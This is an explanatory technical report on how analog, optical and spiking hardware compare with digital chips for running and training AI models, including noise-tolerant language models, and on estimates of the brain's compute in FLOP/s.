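Neural networks do other calculations between their matrix multiplications. HERMES does these in digital circuits, which also convert each array's output to a 16-bit floating-point number, correct it for converter errors, and round it to an 8-bit integer for the next array. So the chip does perform some FLOPs, but its 63.1 TOPS figure counts only the matrix multiplications.

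This extra work limits how much a faster array can help. Suppose a digital chip spends 90% of its time multiplying by fixed weights, and an analog array does that part 100 times faster. If the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the whole task runs only about 9 times faster.

Attention is particularly hard to compute in an analog array because it multiplies values the model has just calculated by values from earlier tokens, so neither set can be stored in the array in advance. Karfakis and Gupta leave these multiplications to digital circuits. In a standard Transformer layer of width *d*, the fixed weights require about 24*d*² operations per token, and attention to *n* earlier tokens requires about 4*nd*. At a width of 8,192, attention requires 20% as many operations as the fixed weights when there are 10,000 earlier tokens, and twice as many when there are 100,000.

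Writing the new values into the array would be too slow. To set a phase-change device, the chip sends a pulse, measures the conductance, and repeats until it is close enough to the target. HERMES can do this for 256 devices at a time. If each group of 256 needed 20 one-microsecond rounds, writing one device at each of the 65,536 crossings would take about 5 milliseconds, enough time for 51,000 reads. The devices also wear out after a limited number of writes. Slow writing and wear matter little when a trained model keeps the same weights for months, but training changes the weights at every step.

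### IBM's speech chip

Ambrogio and colleagues measured a different IBM chip on two speech tasks. The chip has 34 arrays of phase-change memory, takes 8-bit inputs and has no digital processor of its own. The larger task was to transcribe speech with a standard network from the MLPerf benchmark. The team spread the network's 45 million weights over five chips and did the remaining calculations on an ordinary computer.

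| What the figure covers | TOPS per watt | Femtojoules per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| One array at its peak | 20.0 | 100 |
| The most efficient of the five chips | 12.4 | 161 |
| All five chips | 7.09 | 282 |
| All five chips plus the digital work | 6.94 | 288 |
| The same, with a more accurate first layer | 6.70 | 298 |

Most of the drop comes from moving data between arrays and from leaving some arrays unused. One of the five chips used only 13 of its 34 arrays but still needed much of its communication circuitry. The digital work makes little difference because the arrays did 325 operations for every digital operation (88 with the more accurate first layer). Ambrogio and colleagues measured the power the analog chips used, but estimated the energy for the digital work by simulating circuits that a future chip might include.

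The complete analog system would process an estimated 547 recordings per second per watt, 14 times as many as the most efficient digital system submitted to MLPerf. This comparison doesn't depend on counting operations, but the two systems weren't equally accurate. The analog system got 9.3% of words wrong, which is above the benchmark's limit of 8.4%, while the same network in software got 7.5% wrong. MLPerf also measures the power of a complete server at the wall socket, whereas the analog figure is for chips and simulated circuits.

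On the smaller task, recognising spoken keywords, the chip did stay within the accuracy limit. It was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 86.75% for the same network in software, and took 2.4 microseconds per recording, a seventh of the best time in MLPerf. The network was simpler than the one MLPerf proposes, which is 90% accurate.

### Two optical machines

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft computer that does the same calculation with light. The brightness of a small lamp represents an input, a pixel that lets part of the light through represents a weight, and a detector adds up the light from a column of pixels. Analog electronics then process the 16 results and feed them back to the lamps. Each pass through this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine repeats it until the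 values settle.

The machine has 256 weights with 9-bit precision. Kalinin and colleagues used it to classify small images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation 99.8% of the time. But a digital layer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16. This layer and a small digital output layer took about 25,400 operations, while the optical loop took about 4,600 over nine rounds, so most of the arithmetic was digital. The values settled in 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled them for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

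Microsoft projects an efficiency of 500 TOPS per watt, more than 100 times the 4.5 it gives for the latest GPUs. The projection is for a machine with 100 million weights that completes a round every half a nanosecond, which would give it about 16 million times the throughput of the one Microsoft built. It also counts every round as useful work, but on the image tasks, the nine-round network was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network of the same size that needs one round. If only one round in nine is useful, the projection falls to about 56 TOPS per watt, which is still 12 times the GPU figure. Other tasks may benefit more from the extra rounds.

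The American company Lightmatter has built a much larger optical processor. Physics World reports that it has four 128 × 128 arrays and has run the image model ResNet and the language model BERT. One pass through all four arrays takes 131,072 operations, the same as one read of the 256 × 256 array above. The processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about one pass every 2 nanoseconds.

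Lightmatter's optical processor draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, so its efficiency is about 0.8 TOPS per watt. Microsoft's GPU figure is for 8-bit operations. An H100 runs 16-bit operations at half its 8-bit rate, and halving Microsoft's figure in the same way gives about 2.2 TOPS per watt, nearly three times the optical processor's efficiency. The processor's "16-bit" label refers to a format in which blocks of numbers share a scale, and does not show that each optical multiplication is accurate to 16 bits. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* gives an average accuracy of 7.61 bits for PACE, another optical machine. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* calls the processor a look-ahead and says the problem to solve today is connecting chips.

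In newer work, complete systems still fall short of projections. Ambrogio and colleagues cited a simulation in which analog systems were 40 to 140 times as efficient as GPUs, but noted that it relied on features nobody had yet shown in hardware. In 2026, Karfakis and Gupta still cited the same range as a projection. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) lists converters, inaccurate writing to memory and differences between devices as problems for in-memory chips.

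### "1,000 times faster than a GPU"

In October 2025, a team at Peking University announced an analog system that could have 1,000 times the throughput of the best digital processors. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built to solve equations of the form *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known matrix and *x* is an unknown list of numbers. Such equations are common in wireless communication and scientific computing, but running a neural network mostly requires multiplication.

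The system reaches high precision by repeatedly correcting a rough answer. Take the equation 4*x* = 10, whose answer is 2.5, and suppose an analog circuit always gives results 20% too low. Its first answer is 2. A precise multiplication shows that 4 × 2 falls short of 10 by 2, so the circuit next solves 4*x* = 2 and gets 0.4, for a total of 2.4. Two more rounds bring the total to 2.48 and then 2.496. Zuo and colleagues gained about 3 bits of precision per round and reached 24 bits after nine or ten rounds.

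The system also does the precise multiplications in analog, but it splits each number into short pieces and combines the results digitally. One 4 × 4 problem with 12-bit numbers took 288 low-precision array multiplications over three rounds and still left errors of about 0.001. A digital processor could solve it with about 60 operations. The analog approach becomes attractive only for larger matrices, because its time per round stays nearly constant while the digital work grows with the cube of the matrix size.

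Zuo and colleagues calculated throughput by dividing the number of operations a digital processor would need by the time the analog system takes. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the usual count is 128³, or about 2.1 million operations. But a digital processor can do most of this work once per matrix, after which each new right-hand side *b* takes only about 33,000 operations. The analog system also needs setup for each matrix, which must first be written into its devices. It is therefore most useful for solving many equations with the same matrix, where the usual count overstates the digital work needed per equation by a factor of about 64.

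Zuo and colleagues also made the comparison with a single GPU core, scaling down the GPU figures on the reasoning that a GPU's throughput grows in proportion to its number of cores. An H100 has 16,896 cores, each with a peak of about 4 billion 32-bit operations a second, so a system 1,000 times as fast as one core would have only about 6% of the whole chip's peak throughput.

Even the speed advantage over one GPU core is mostly projected. The team's equation-solving circuit used 8 × 8 arrays, and the largest matrix they solved was 16 × 16. From measured circuit speeds, they projected that a system with 32 × 32 arrays would be about 10 times as fast as a GPU core on a 128 × 128 matrix. Using a single 128 × 128 array would multiply the speed by about 10 again, and faster circuits would multiply it by 4. The three factors together give about 400, which the team describes as "up to three orders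 of magnitude".

Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) qualifies the speed claim with the phrase "with future improvements". The headline of Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* omits that condition and says the chip "is 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia GPUs".

A fair test would use chips of similar size or price and have them solve the same batch of equations to the same accuracy. It would measure the time and energy for the whole batch, including writing the matrices. The H100 might run far below its peak on a few small matrices, but a batch of thousands could keep most of its cores busy. The analog designers could likewise put many solvers on one chip. The energy comparison doesn't depend on the number of cores, and with measured circuit speeds, the analog chip's projected energy advantage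 is 3 to 5 times for a 128 × 128 matrix. That estimate is more useful than the figure of 1,000, though both assume arrays larger than those the team built.

### Spiking chips and synaptic operations

Some brain-inspired chips use a different unit. They run spiking neural networks, in which an artificial neuron sends out a pulse, or spike, only when its accumulated input passes a threshold. These chips can be digital, like Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, or use analog circuits for their neurons, like Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS.

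Engineers often rate these chips in synaptic operations per second. In one synaptic operation, a spike passes through a connection and changes the receiving neuron's stored value by that connection's weight. A spike is either present or absent, so the update usually takes an addition but no multiplication.

Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs. An ordinary network does a million multiply-accumulates, or 2 million operations, each time it uses the layer. In a spiking network where 5% of the inputs spike at each time step, the layer does 50,000 synaptic operations per step. If the spiking network needs 20 steps to do the task as well as the ordinary one, each synaptic operation replaces two ordinary operations, but if it needs 100 steps, each replaces 0.4.

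## How well do AI models run on analog hardware?

Language models can run on analog hardware with a loss of a few percentage points in test scores if engineers first adapt the model to the noise or run its most sensitive layers on digital circuits. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations of models with at most 16 billion parameters. Training on analog hardware is much further behind. In the cases that allow a comparison, one analog operation is roughly equivalent to one 4-bit digital operation, but this ratio depends on the task. It also doesn't account for digital hardware's ability to copy weights exactly.

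### Retraining a model to tolerate noise

When a chip writes a weight into a memory device, the conductance ends up slightly off target, an error called programming noise. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on two language models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. They simulated the analog arrays on ordinary computers, using a noise model taken from IBM's HERMES chip. In the simulation, the arrays multiplied by the fixed weights, and digital circuits did the remaining computation, including attention.

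The noise reduced Phi-3-mini's average score on nine tests from 70.0% to 62.0%. To recover some of the loss, Büchel and colleagues used the original model to generate 20 billion tokens of text and trained a copy to reproduce its predictions. At every training step, they added new random noise to the copy's weights in software, typically 2–3% of the largest weight for each output. This trained the copy to work even when its weights are slightly wrong.

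The team also clipped the largest weights after each training step, which helped even more than adding noise. A chip has to fit the largest weight into its range of conductances, so a few very large weights push all the others towards the bottom of the range, where phase-change devices have a worse signal-to-noise ratio.

Retraining raised the average to 66.2%, even though this test included rounding by 8-bit converters and the test of the unmodified model did not. The retraining took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs. It used about 4.6 × 10²⁰ digital FLOPs by the 6*ND* rule, but less than 1% as many tokens as the original training.

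Training a model for low digital precision gives less protection against programming noise. A version of Phi-3-mini trained for 4-bit weights scored 65.7% without the noise and 60.6% with it. Rounding always moves a given weight to the same value, so a model can learn to compensate for it, but programming noise differs from chip to chip.

Noise can also weaken the effect of a model's safety training. The unmodified Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests without noise and 73% with it, although the result varied by several percentage points between simulated chips. The retrained model's refusal rate hardly changed, going from 81.5% to 80.7% with noise.

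Another method needs less computation because it keeps the main weights fixed and trains only small additional matrices, called low-rank adapters. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) used reinforcement learning to raise the reasoning score of Llama 3.1 8B under analog noise from 38.0% to 70.7%. The gap between the analog and digital scores only halved, from nearly 30 points to about 15. These figures imply that the digital score rose too, from about 68% to about 86%.

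### Inference without retraining

Karfakis and Gupta changed how the chip stores the model's weights, without changing the model's training. Suppose four weights are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and each device has a random error of 2% of the largest stored value, or 0.16. The chip could instead store four mixtures of these weights, each equal to half their sum with a different pattern of plus and minus signs. All four mixtures are 4, so the error per device is only 0.08. Digital circuits then undo the mixing without making the errors larger.

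The method also subtracts the average input before the analog multiplication and adds its contribution back digitally. Together these steps add less than 1% to the number of operations. Karfakis and Gupta simulated arrays of phase-change and resistive memory as they would be one day after programming, when the stored weights had an effective precision of about 4 bits.

| Source | Model | Simulated memory | Digital score | Analog, unmodified | Analog, adapted |
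|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | Phase-change | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Büchel and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Phase-change | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4 (14 billion) | Resistive, 6-bit converters | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |
| Karfakis and Gupta | ViT-B/16 (images) | Resistive, 6-bit converters | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% |

The two teams used different tests and noise, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Karfakis and Gupta also reproduced the setting of *Analog Foundation Models*, where retraining still did slightly better than their method. Phi-3-mini scored 79.7% with retraining and 78.4% with their method, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 45.5% and 42.8%. Their method worked best on large models, which also take the most compute to retrain.

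However, all four language tests that Karfakis and Gupta averaged are multiple-choice. A model can do well on these and still fail when it has to write a long answer.

### Errors that build up from token to token

Most language models generate text from left to right and can't change a token once they have generated it, and every later token depends on it. If noise makes a model write 17 × 6 = 112 instead of 102, the next steps of its calculation will usually use 112.

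Noise can harm long answers more than short ones because each token is another chance for a fatal mistake. If noise causes such a mistake in 0.3% of tokens, a one-token answer avoids it 99.7% of the time, but a 100-token solution does so only 74% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰). The unmodified Phi-3-mini shows a similar pattern. Noise lowered its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, from 91.1% to 89.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, its score fell from 79.9% to 58.5%, which is 73% of the original score.

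Length is probably not the only cause, because the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, also fell by 10 points. The formula is also too simple because it treats mistakes as independent, while programming noise stays the same throughout an answer and models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion language models, which can postpone difficult choices. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about, so it has more context when it reaches the uncertain ones.

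In this experiment, a cluster of 16 physical analog chips did the multiplications by fixed weights in each Transformer layer, and digital hardware did everything else. The noise was equivalent to a typical error of 15% in each weight. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 51.2% for the left-to-right model Llama-3 8B and from 70.2% to 62.8% for the diffusion model LLaDA-8B.

Those two models differ in training as well as in how they generate text, so Feng and colleagues also compared small models trained the same way. The analog chips raised the loss of a 125-million-parameter left-to-right model by 0.75% and that of a diffusion model of the same size by 0.19%. The left-to-right model still had the lower loss on the chips, at 3.207 compared with 3.242.

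The diffusion model's tolerance does not seem to come from averaging out noise over many rounds. When Feng and colleagues drew new noise for every round in a simulation, the model did no better than with fixed noise. The point at which the model settled a token mattered more. They forced the 125-million-parameter model to settle a token early or late and measured how often the rest of its text then went astray. The rate was 85% when the model settled the token at the start and 30% when it waited eight rounds.

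Diffusion models need many more operations to generate text than left-to-right models do, because they process every position in the text in each round. Without shortcuts, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that writes 256 tokens in 256 rounds does about 10¹⁵ operations, 256 times as many as a left-to-right model of the same size. Feng and colleagues report 1.59 joules for an answer in 256 rounds. If that answer has 256 tokens, this works out to about 660 TOPS per watt, nearly 100 times what IBM measured on its speech chips, so the reported energy probably covers only part of the work.

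### The layers most sensitive to noise

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its attention layers and output layer process every token, so an error there affects the whole text. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports simulations of two such models, OLMoE with 7 billion parameters and DeepSeekMoE with 16 billion. The simulations used programming noise measured on the same IBM chip, and the models were not retrained.

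Moving just OLMoE's attention layers, which hold 3.9% of its parameters, to analog arrays reduced accuracy more than moving seven-eighths of its experts, which hold 81.5%. In DeepSeekMoE, moving just the attention layers, just the output layer, or just a shared expert that processes every token reduced accuracy more than moving all the other experts together.

Experts also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Chowdhury and colleagues proved in a simplified model that experts for common tokens develop larger weights, which have larger programming errors. They therefore ranked the experts by the size of their largest neurons and ran the highest-ranked ones on digital hardware. The table shows OLMoE's average score on eight tests.

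| Digital part of OLMoE | Share of parameters | Score at measured noise | Score at 2.5 times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.1% | 49.7% |
| Attention and output layer | 5.4% | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, plus an eighth of the experts | 17.0% | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| The same, plus a quarter of the experts | 28.7% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Digital circuits do a larger share of the computation than their share of the parameters suggests. OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so each token uses all of the 5.4% of parameters that are digital but only an eighth of the other 94.6%, which is 11.8% of the total. Digital circuits therefore do about 31% of the multiplications by fixed weights, even in the hybrid with the smallest digital share.

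### The exchange rate at matched accuracy

Since analog and digital chips make different errors, the fairest comparison is at settings where they do the same task equally well. For AI models, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on analog hardware and record its score on a task.
2. Find the lowest digital precision at which the model gets the same score.
3. Compare the operations, energy and time that each machine needs for the whole task.

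The Phi-3-mini scores that Büchel and colleagues report are enough for the first two steps, although they compare only 4-bit and 16-bit precision.

| Test | 16-bit digital | Analog, not retrained | 4-bit digital, not retrained | Analog, retrained | The retrained model in 4-bit digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 91.1% | 89.0% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| MMLU | 69.4% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
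| HellaSwag | 83.5% | 73.4% | 72.4% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| BoolQ | 78.6% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% | 68.5% | 71.4% | 71.3% |

Without retraining, the noisy analog model scores within a point of the 4-bit one on the first four tests but 10 points lower on GSM8K. An analog operation in this model is therefore worth about one 4-bit operation for a short answer and less for a mathematics problem. Retraining closes the gap on GSM8K but leaves the analog model 3 points behind on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

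The match also depends on how engineers round the digital model. The 4-bit model without retraining uses fixed ranges for its inputs, as analog chips do. A digital chip can set a new range for every token, which raises the 4-bit score on GSM8K to 74.8%, higher than either analog version.

Both machines do the same number of operations here, about 7.6 billion per token, so any advantage must be in energy or time. Büchel and colleagues didn't measure either. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated both for OLMoE, but compared their designs with a digital chip using 16-bit numbers. The digital chip generates 10.6 tokens per joule. The smallest hybrid generates 124, about 12 times as many, and the fully analog version generates almost 24,000, about 2,300 times as many.

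If OLMoE could match those analog scores with 4-bit digital weights, the digital chip would need to read only a quarter as much data. Memory bandwidth usually limits text generation in small batches, so the digital chip could become up to four times as efficient. The hybrid's advantage would then fall to about 3 times and the fully analog version's to about 570 times, though the hybrid could recover some of its lead by using 4 bits in its own digital part. The fully analog figure is also doubtful because dividing speed by efficiency gives a power of 0.03 watts for an analog system holding 7 billion weights, compared with 400 watts for the digital chip. That leaves very little power for circuits outside the arrays.

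An analog machine can also make up for noise with extra operations. Diffusion models are a clear example, because they improve with more rounds and each round takes the same number of operations. The next table uses the GSM8K scores that Feng and colleagues measured for LLaDA-8B. The digital equivalents are interpolated between those scores.

| Rounds on analog chips | Score | Digital rounds for the same score | Value of one analog operation |
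|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.3% | About 88 | 0.69 digital operations |
| 256 | 62.8% | About 123 | 0.48 |
| 512 | 71.2% | About 306 | 0.60 |

The same calculation gives only 0.27 to 0.29 for the 125-million-parameter diffusion model, measured by its loss on text. The rate therefore varies by more than a factor of 2 on the same chips, depending on the model, the task and the target score.

Left-to-right models can also use extra operations by writing several answers and choosing the best. When Büchel and colleagues did this on a mathematics test, the gap between the noisy retrained model and the original digital model shrank by 3.6 points for Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.4 points for Phi-3-mini.

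### Training on analog hardware

Training has to change weights by tiny amounts, and analog memory is bad at this because many devices have a limited number of distinguishable states.

*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) simulates devices with 100 states. If the weights range from −1 to 1, adjacent states are 0.02 apart. A typical training update at the paper's settings is at most about 0.0001, or 1/200 of that gap. Rounding to the nearest state would therefore lose these updates, as BF16 rounding does with small updates in digital training.

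One remedy is to add up the small updates in digital memory and send a pulse to the device only when the total reaches a full step. Researchers tested this on low-rank adapters for question answering, scoring each answer by how much it overlapped with the correct one. With noisy inputs, Llama-3.2-1B scored 23.7% with the digital memory and 9.0% without it, about the same as a model with no adapter training (9.1%). Llama-3-8B scored 43.9% with the digital memory and 30.3% without it.

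Coarse devices still degrade models somewhat, even with this remedy. Li and colleagues adapted a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, to follow instructions and measured its loss on new examples. The loss was 0.682 with digital weights, 0.712 with 100-state devices and 0.790 with 20-state devices.

The upward and downward steps also differ in size. If a positive pulse raises a weight by 0.02 and a negative one lowers it by 0.015, ten pulses in each direction leave the weight 0.05 too high instead of canceling out. Training involves many reversals, so the errors can build up.

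In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) kept part of the training calculation digital. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token: two to run the model forward, two to pass the error backward and two to calculate how the weight should change. Simulated analog arrays ran the forward and backward passes, and digital circuits calculated the weight changes. Even if the analog work used no energy, digital circuits would still have to do a third of the usual 6*ND* operations.

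The third part needs high precision because contributions from different examples largely cancel. If one example contributes a change of +10.0 and another −9.9, the total is 0.1, and a 1% error in either number would be about as large as that total.

With this division of labour, Wu and colleagues simulated the training of Transformers with up to 124 million parameters. The loss was always higher than with digital training, but it fell at a similar rate as the number of parameters, *N*, increased. It was proportional to *N*⁻⁰·²³¹ for analog training and *N*⁻⁰·²³⁸ for digital. If those trends continued, the ratio between the two losses would grow by only about 5% for a model 1,000 times as large. A developer could offset that increase with about 22% more parameters, which would require about 50% more compute if the training data grew in proportion. However, the trends are based on only five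 model sizes, and real chips may have faults that the simulation leaves out.

Physical demonstrations are far smaller than simulated ones. The largest published example with its trained weights in physical analog memory appears to be from 2018, when a team led by Stefano Ambrogio at IBM trained networks with up to 204,900 weights, using software for part of the work. Wu and colleagues' largest simulated model is about 600 times that size. *Optical training of large-scale Transformers and deep neural networks with direct feedback alignment* (2024) describes using an optical processor to help train models with more than a billion parameters. But that processor only multiplied errors by a fixed random matrix, and digital hardware stored and updated the weights.

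### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that analog learning machines would have a deeper disadvantage, because the weights learned on one chip would be useless on any other. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he pointed out that manufacturers spend a great deal of money and energy making digital chips behave identically, so that the same weights work on all of them. They could instead make cheap, irregular analog chips and let each one learn to use its own quirks, but what a chip had learned would be lost when it broke. Hinton called this mortal computation and thought it might be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts.

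In later talks, he drew attention to what such machines would give up. A thousand identical digital copies of a model can each read different text, average the changes to their weights and all gain from everything that any of them has read. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, each copy shares up to 128 billion bits at a time. Irregular analog chips can't do this, because a change that helps one could harm another. One chip could still learn from another's output, but a sentence conveys perhaps 100 bits, so it would take more than a billion sentences to convey as much. (A chip that also passes on the probabilities it gave to other words conveys more.)

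Operation counts don't capture this difference. A thousand digital chips and a thousand irregular analog ones could do the same total number of operations in a year. But the digital chips could produce one model that had learned from all the data, while the analog chips would produce a thousand models that had each learned from a thousandth of it.

Noise-tolerant weights seem to contradict Hinton, because they transfer between chips. Büchel and colleagues tested each model with ten random draws of programming noise, each equivalent to writing the same weights to another chip. Across the ten draws, the standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's GSM8K scores was 8.1 points for the unmodified model and 1.0 after retraining. The retrained copies perform almost equally well on the task, even though their weights are not exactly the same.

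This differs from what Hinton described, because Büchel and colleagues trained their models on digital hardware and prevented them from relying on the quirks of any one chip. Their method also needs chips that measure and correct each device until its conductance is close to a common target, which is part of the expense Hinton hoped to avoid. The simulated chips differed mainly in programming noise, but real chips have other differences that engineers must measure and correct chip by chip.

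Keeping a digital master copy also helps with drift. Karfakis and Gupta simulated arrays left alone for five days, and with their method the vision models lost at most 1.7 points. If the loss became too large, engineers could write the original weights again from the digital copy, which a chip that had learned on its own would not have.

Hinton's argument is stronger for chips that keep learning. The designs by Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues calculate weight updates digitally, so several analog chips could in principle share them. But the same pulse would change each chip's devices by slightly different amounts, so the copies would gradually diverge unless engineers regularly read out and rewrote the weights. Neither team tested how often this would be necessary or how much energy it would take.

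## How can a brain be given a figure in FLOP/s?

Engineers can compare an analog chip with a digital one by running the same model on both, but nobody knows how to load a model into a brain. Researchers have instead estimated how many FLOP/s a digital computer would need to do what a brain does. A common estimate is about 10¹⁵, but published figures run from 10¹² to beyond 10²⁵, mainly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's physical detail the computer would have to reproduce. All these figures describe a computer that imitates a brain, not the rate at which a brain can do arithmetic, which is far below one FLOP/s.

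### Carlsmith's question

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. The computer had to match the brain only in its inputs and outputs, so it could work in a completely different way.

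Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, an engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, although a better design might need far fewer. But it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to. Carlsmith avoids the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" because he thinks it has the same problem.

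He considers four ways to get a number:

1. Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and count the FLOPs.
2. Find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up.
3. Use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate a maximum.
4. Measure how fast the brain moves information around, and infer how much computing would go with it.

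### Counting spikes

Spiking chips imitate the brain's neurons, which also send out a spike when their input passes a threshold. In the brain, the spike is an electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The strength of the synapse determines how much the voltage changes, so it works like a weight in an artificial network.

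Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out everything else.

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per arrival, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

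The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which used 100 spikes per second. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may also overstate the average because they tend to capture active cells.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per arrival comes from the simplest model of a synapse, which just adds the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage, as a spiking chip does. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. One study he cites put the information in a synapse's strength at 4.7 bits or more, and others put it as low as one bit or less.

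The high figure of 100 allows for complications, such as the effect of a spike in a real neuron building up and fading over some 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, who argued that the brain saves energy by mixing analog and digital computation, allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for this. His lower bound for the whole brain was 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but he assumed 5 spikes a second. At Carlsmith's lower firing rates, the same number of FLOPs per spike would give about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

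Synapses are also unreliable, and a spike often releases no chemicals. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* describes this as puzzling because some synapses transmit almost without failure. A model could imitate a synapse that transmits 30% of spikes by drawing a random number for each spike and skipping the addition 70% of the time. Carlsmith expects this to take little compute, although one neuroscientist he consulted thought the brain might control the randomness in complicated ways.

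The model must also compute when each neuron fires. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks learning would probably fit within the same range, though he is less sure of this. He doubts that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the tissue, would add much to the total, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

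All of this assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With one update per millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes that arrive. The count is higher only because the programmer chose a different way to simulate the same brain.

### Scaling up from vision

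The second method starts from a machine that does part of the brain's work. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

Carlsmith then has to guess two numbers that nobody has measured, and he describes both as "very made-up". He supposes that image recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that a machine would need 100 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2 to recognise images as well as people do. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so on these assumptions 10¹² FLOP/s would match 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. With other guesses he gets anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

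Estimates based on the retina span an even wider range. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's function is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. More recent neural networks predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, and scaling them up to a whole retina gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else. Scaling up to the brain therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second from Moravec's figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from the neural networks.

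Moravec's figure is probably too low, because the retina also does things like anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light, but the networks may use far more operations than the retina's job requires. The two estimates for the same piece of tissue differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Much of this difference depends on whether the machine has to do a simple version of the retina's job or predict its exact output.

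### Energy and communication

The third method relies on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ideal computer running on the same power could therefore do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10²¹ if each erased eight. With the multiplier circuits that chips use today, the limit would be about 10¹⁹.

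These limits apply to computers that erase bits whenever they calculate. In theory, a machine can do long calculations while erasing very few bits, and nobody has shown that the brain's operations resemble FLOPs in how many bits they erase. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than these limits, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it wouldn't.

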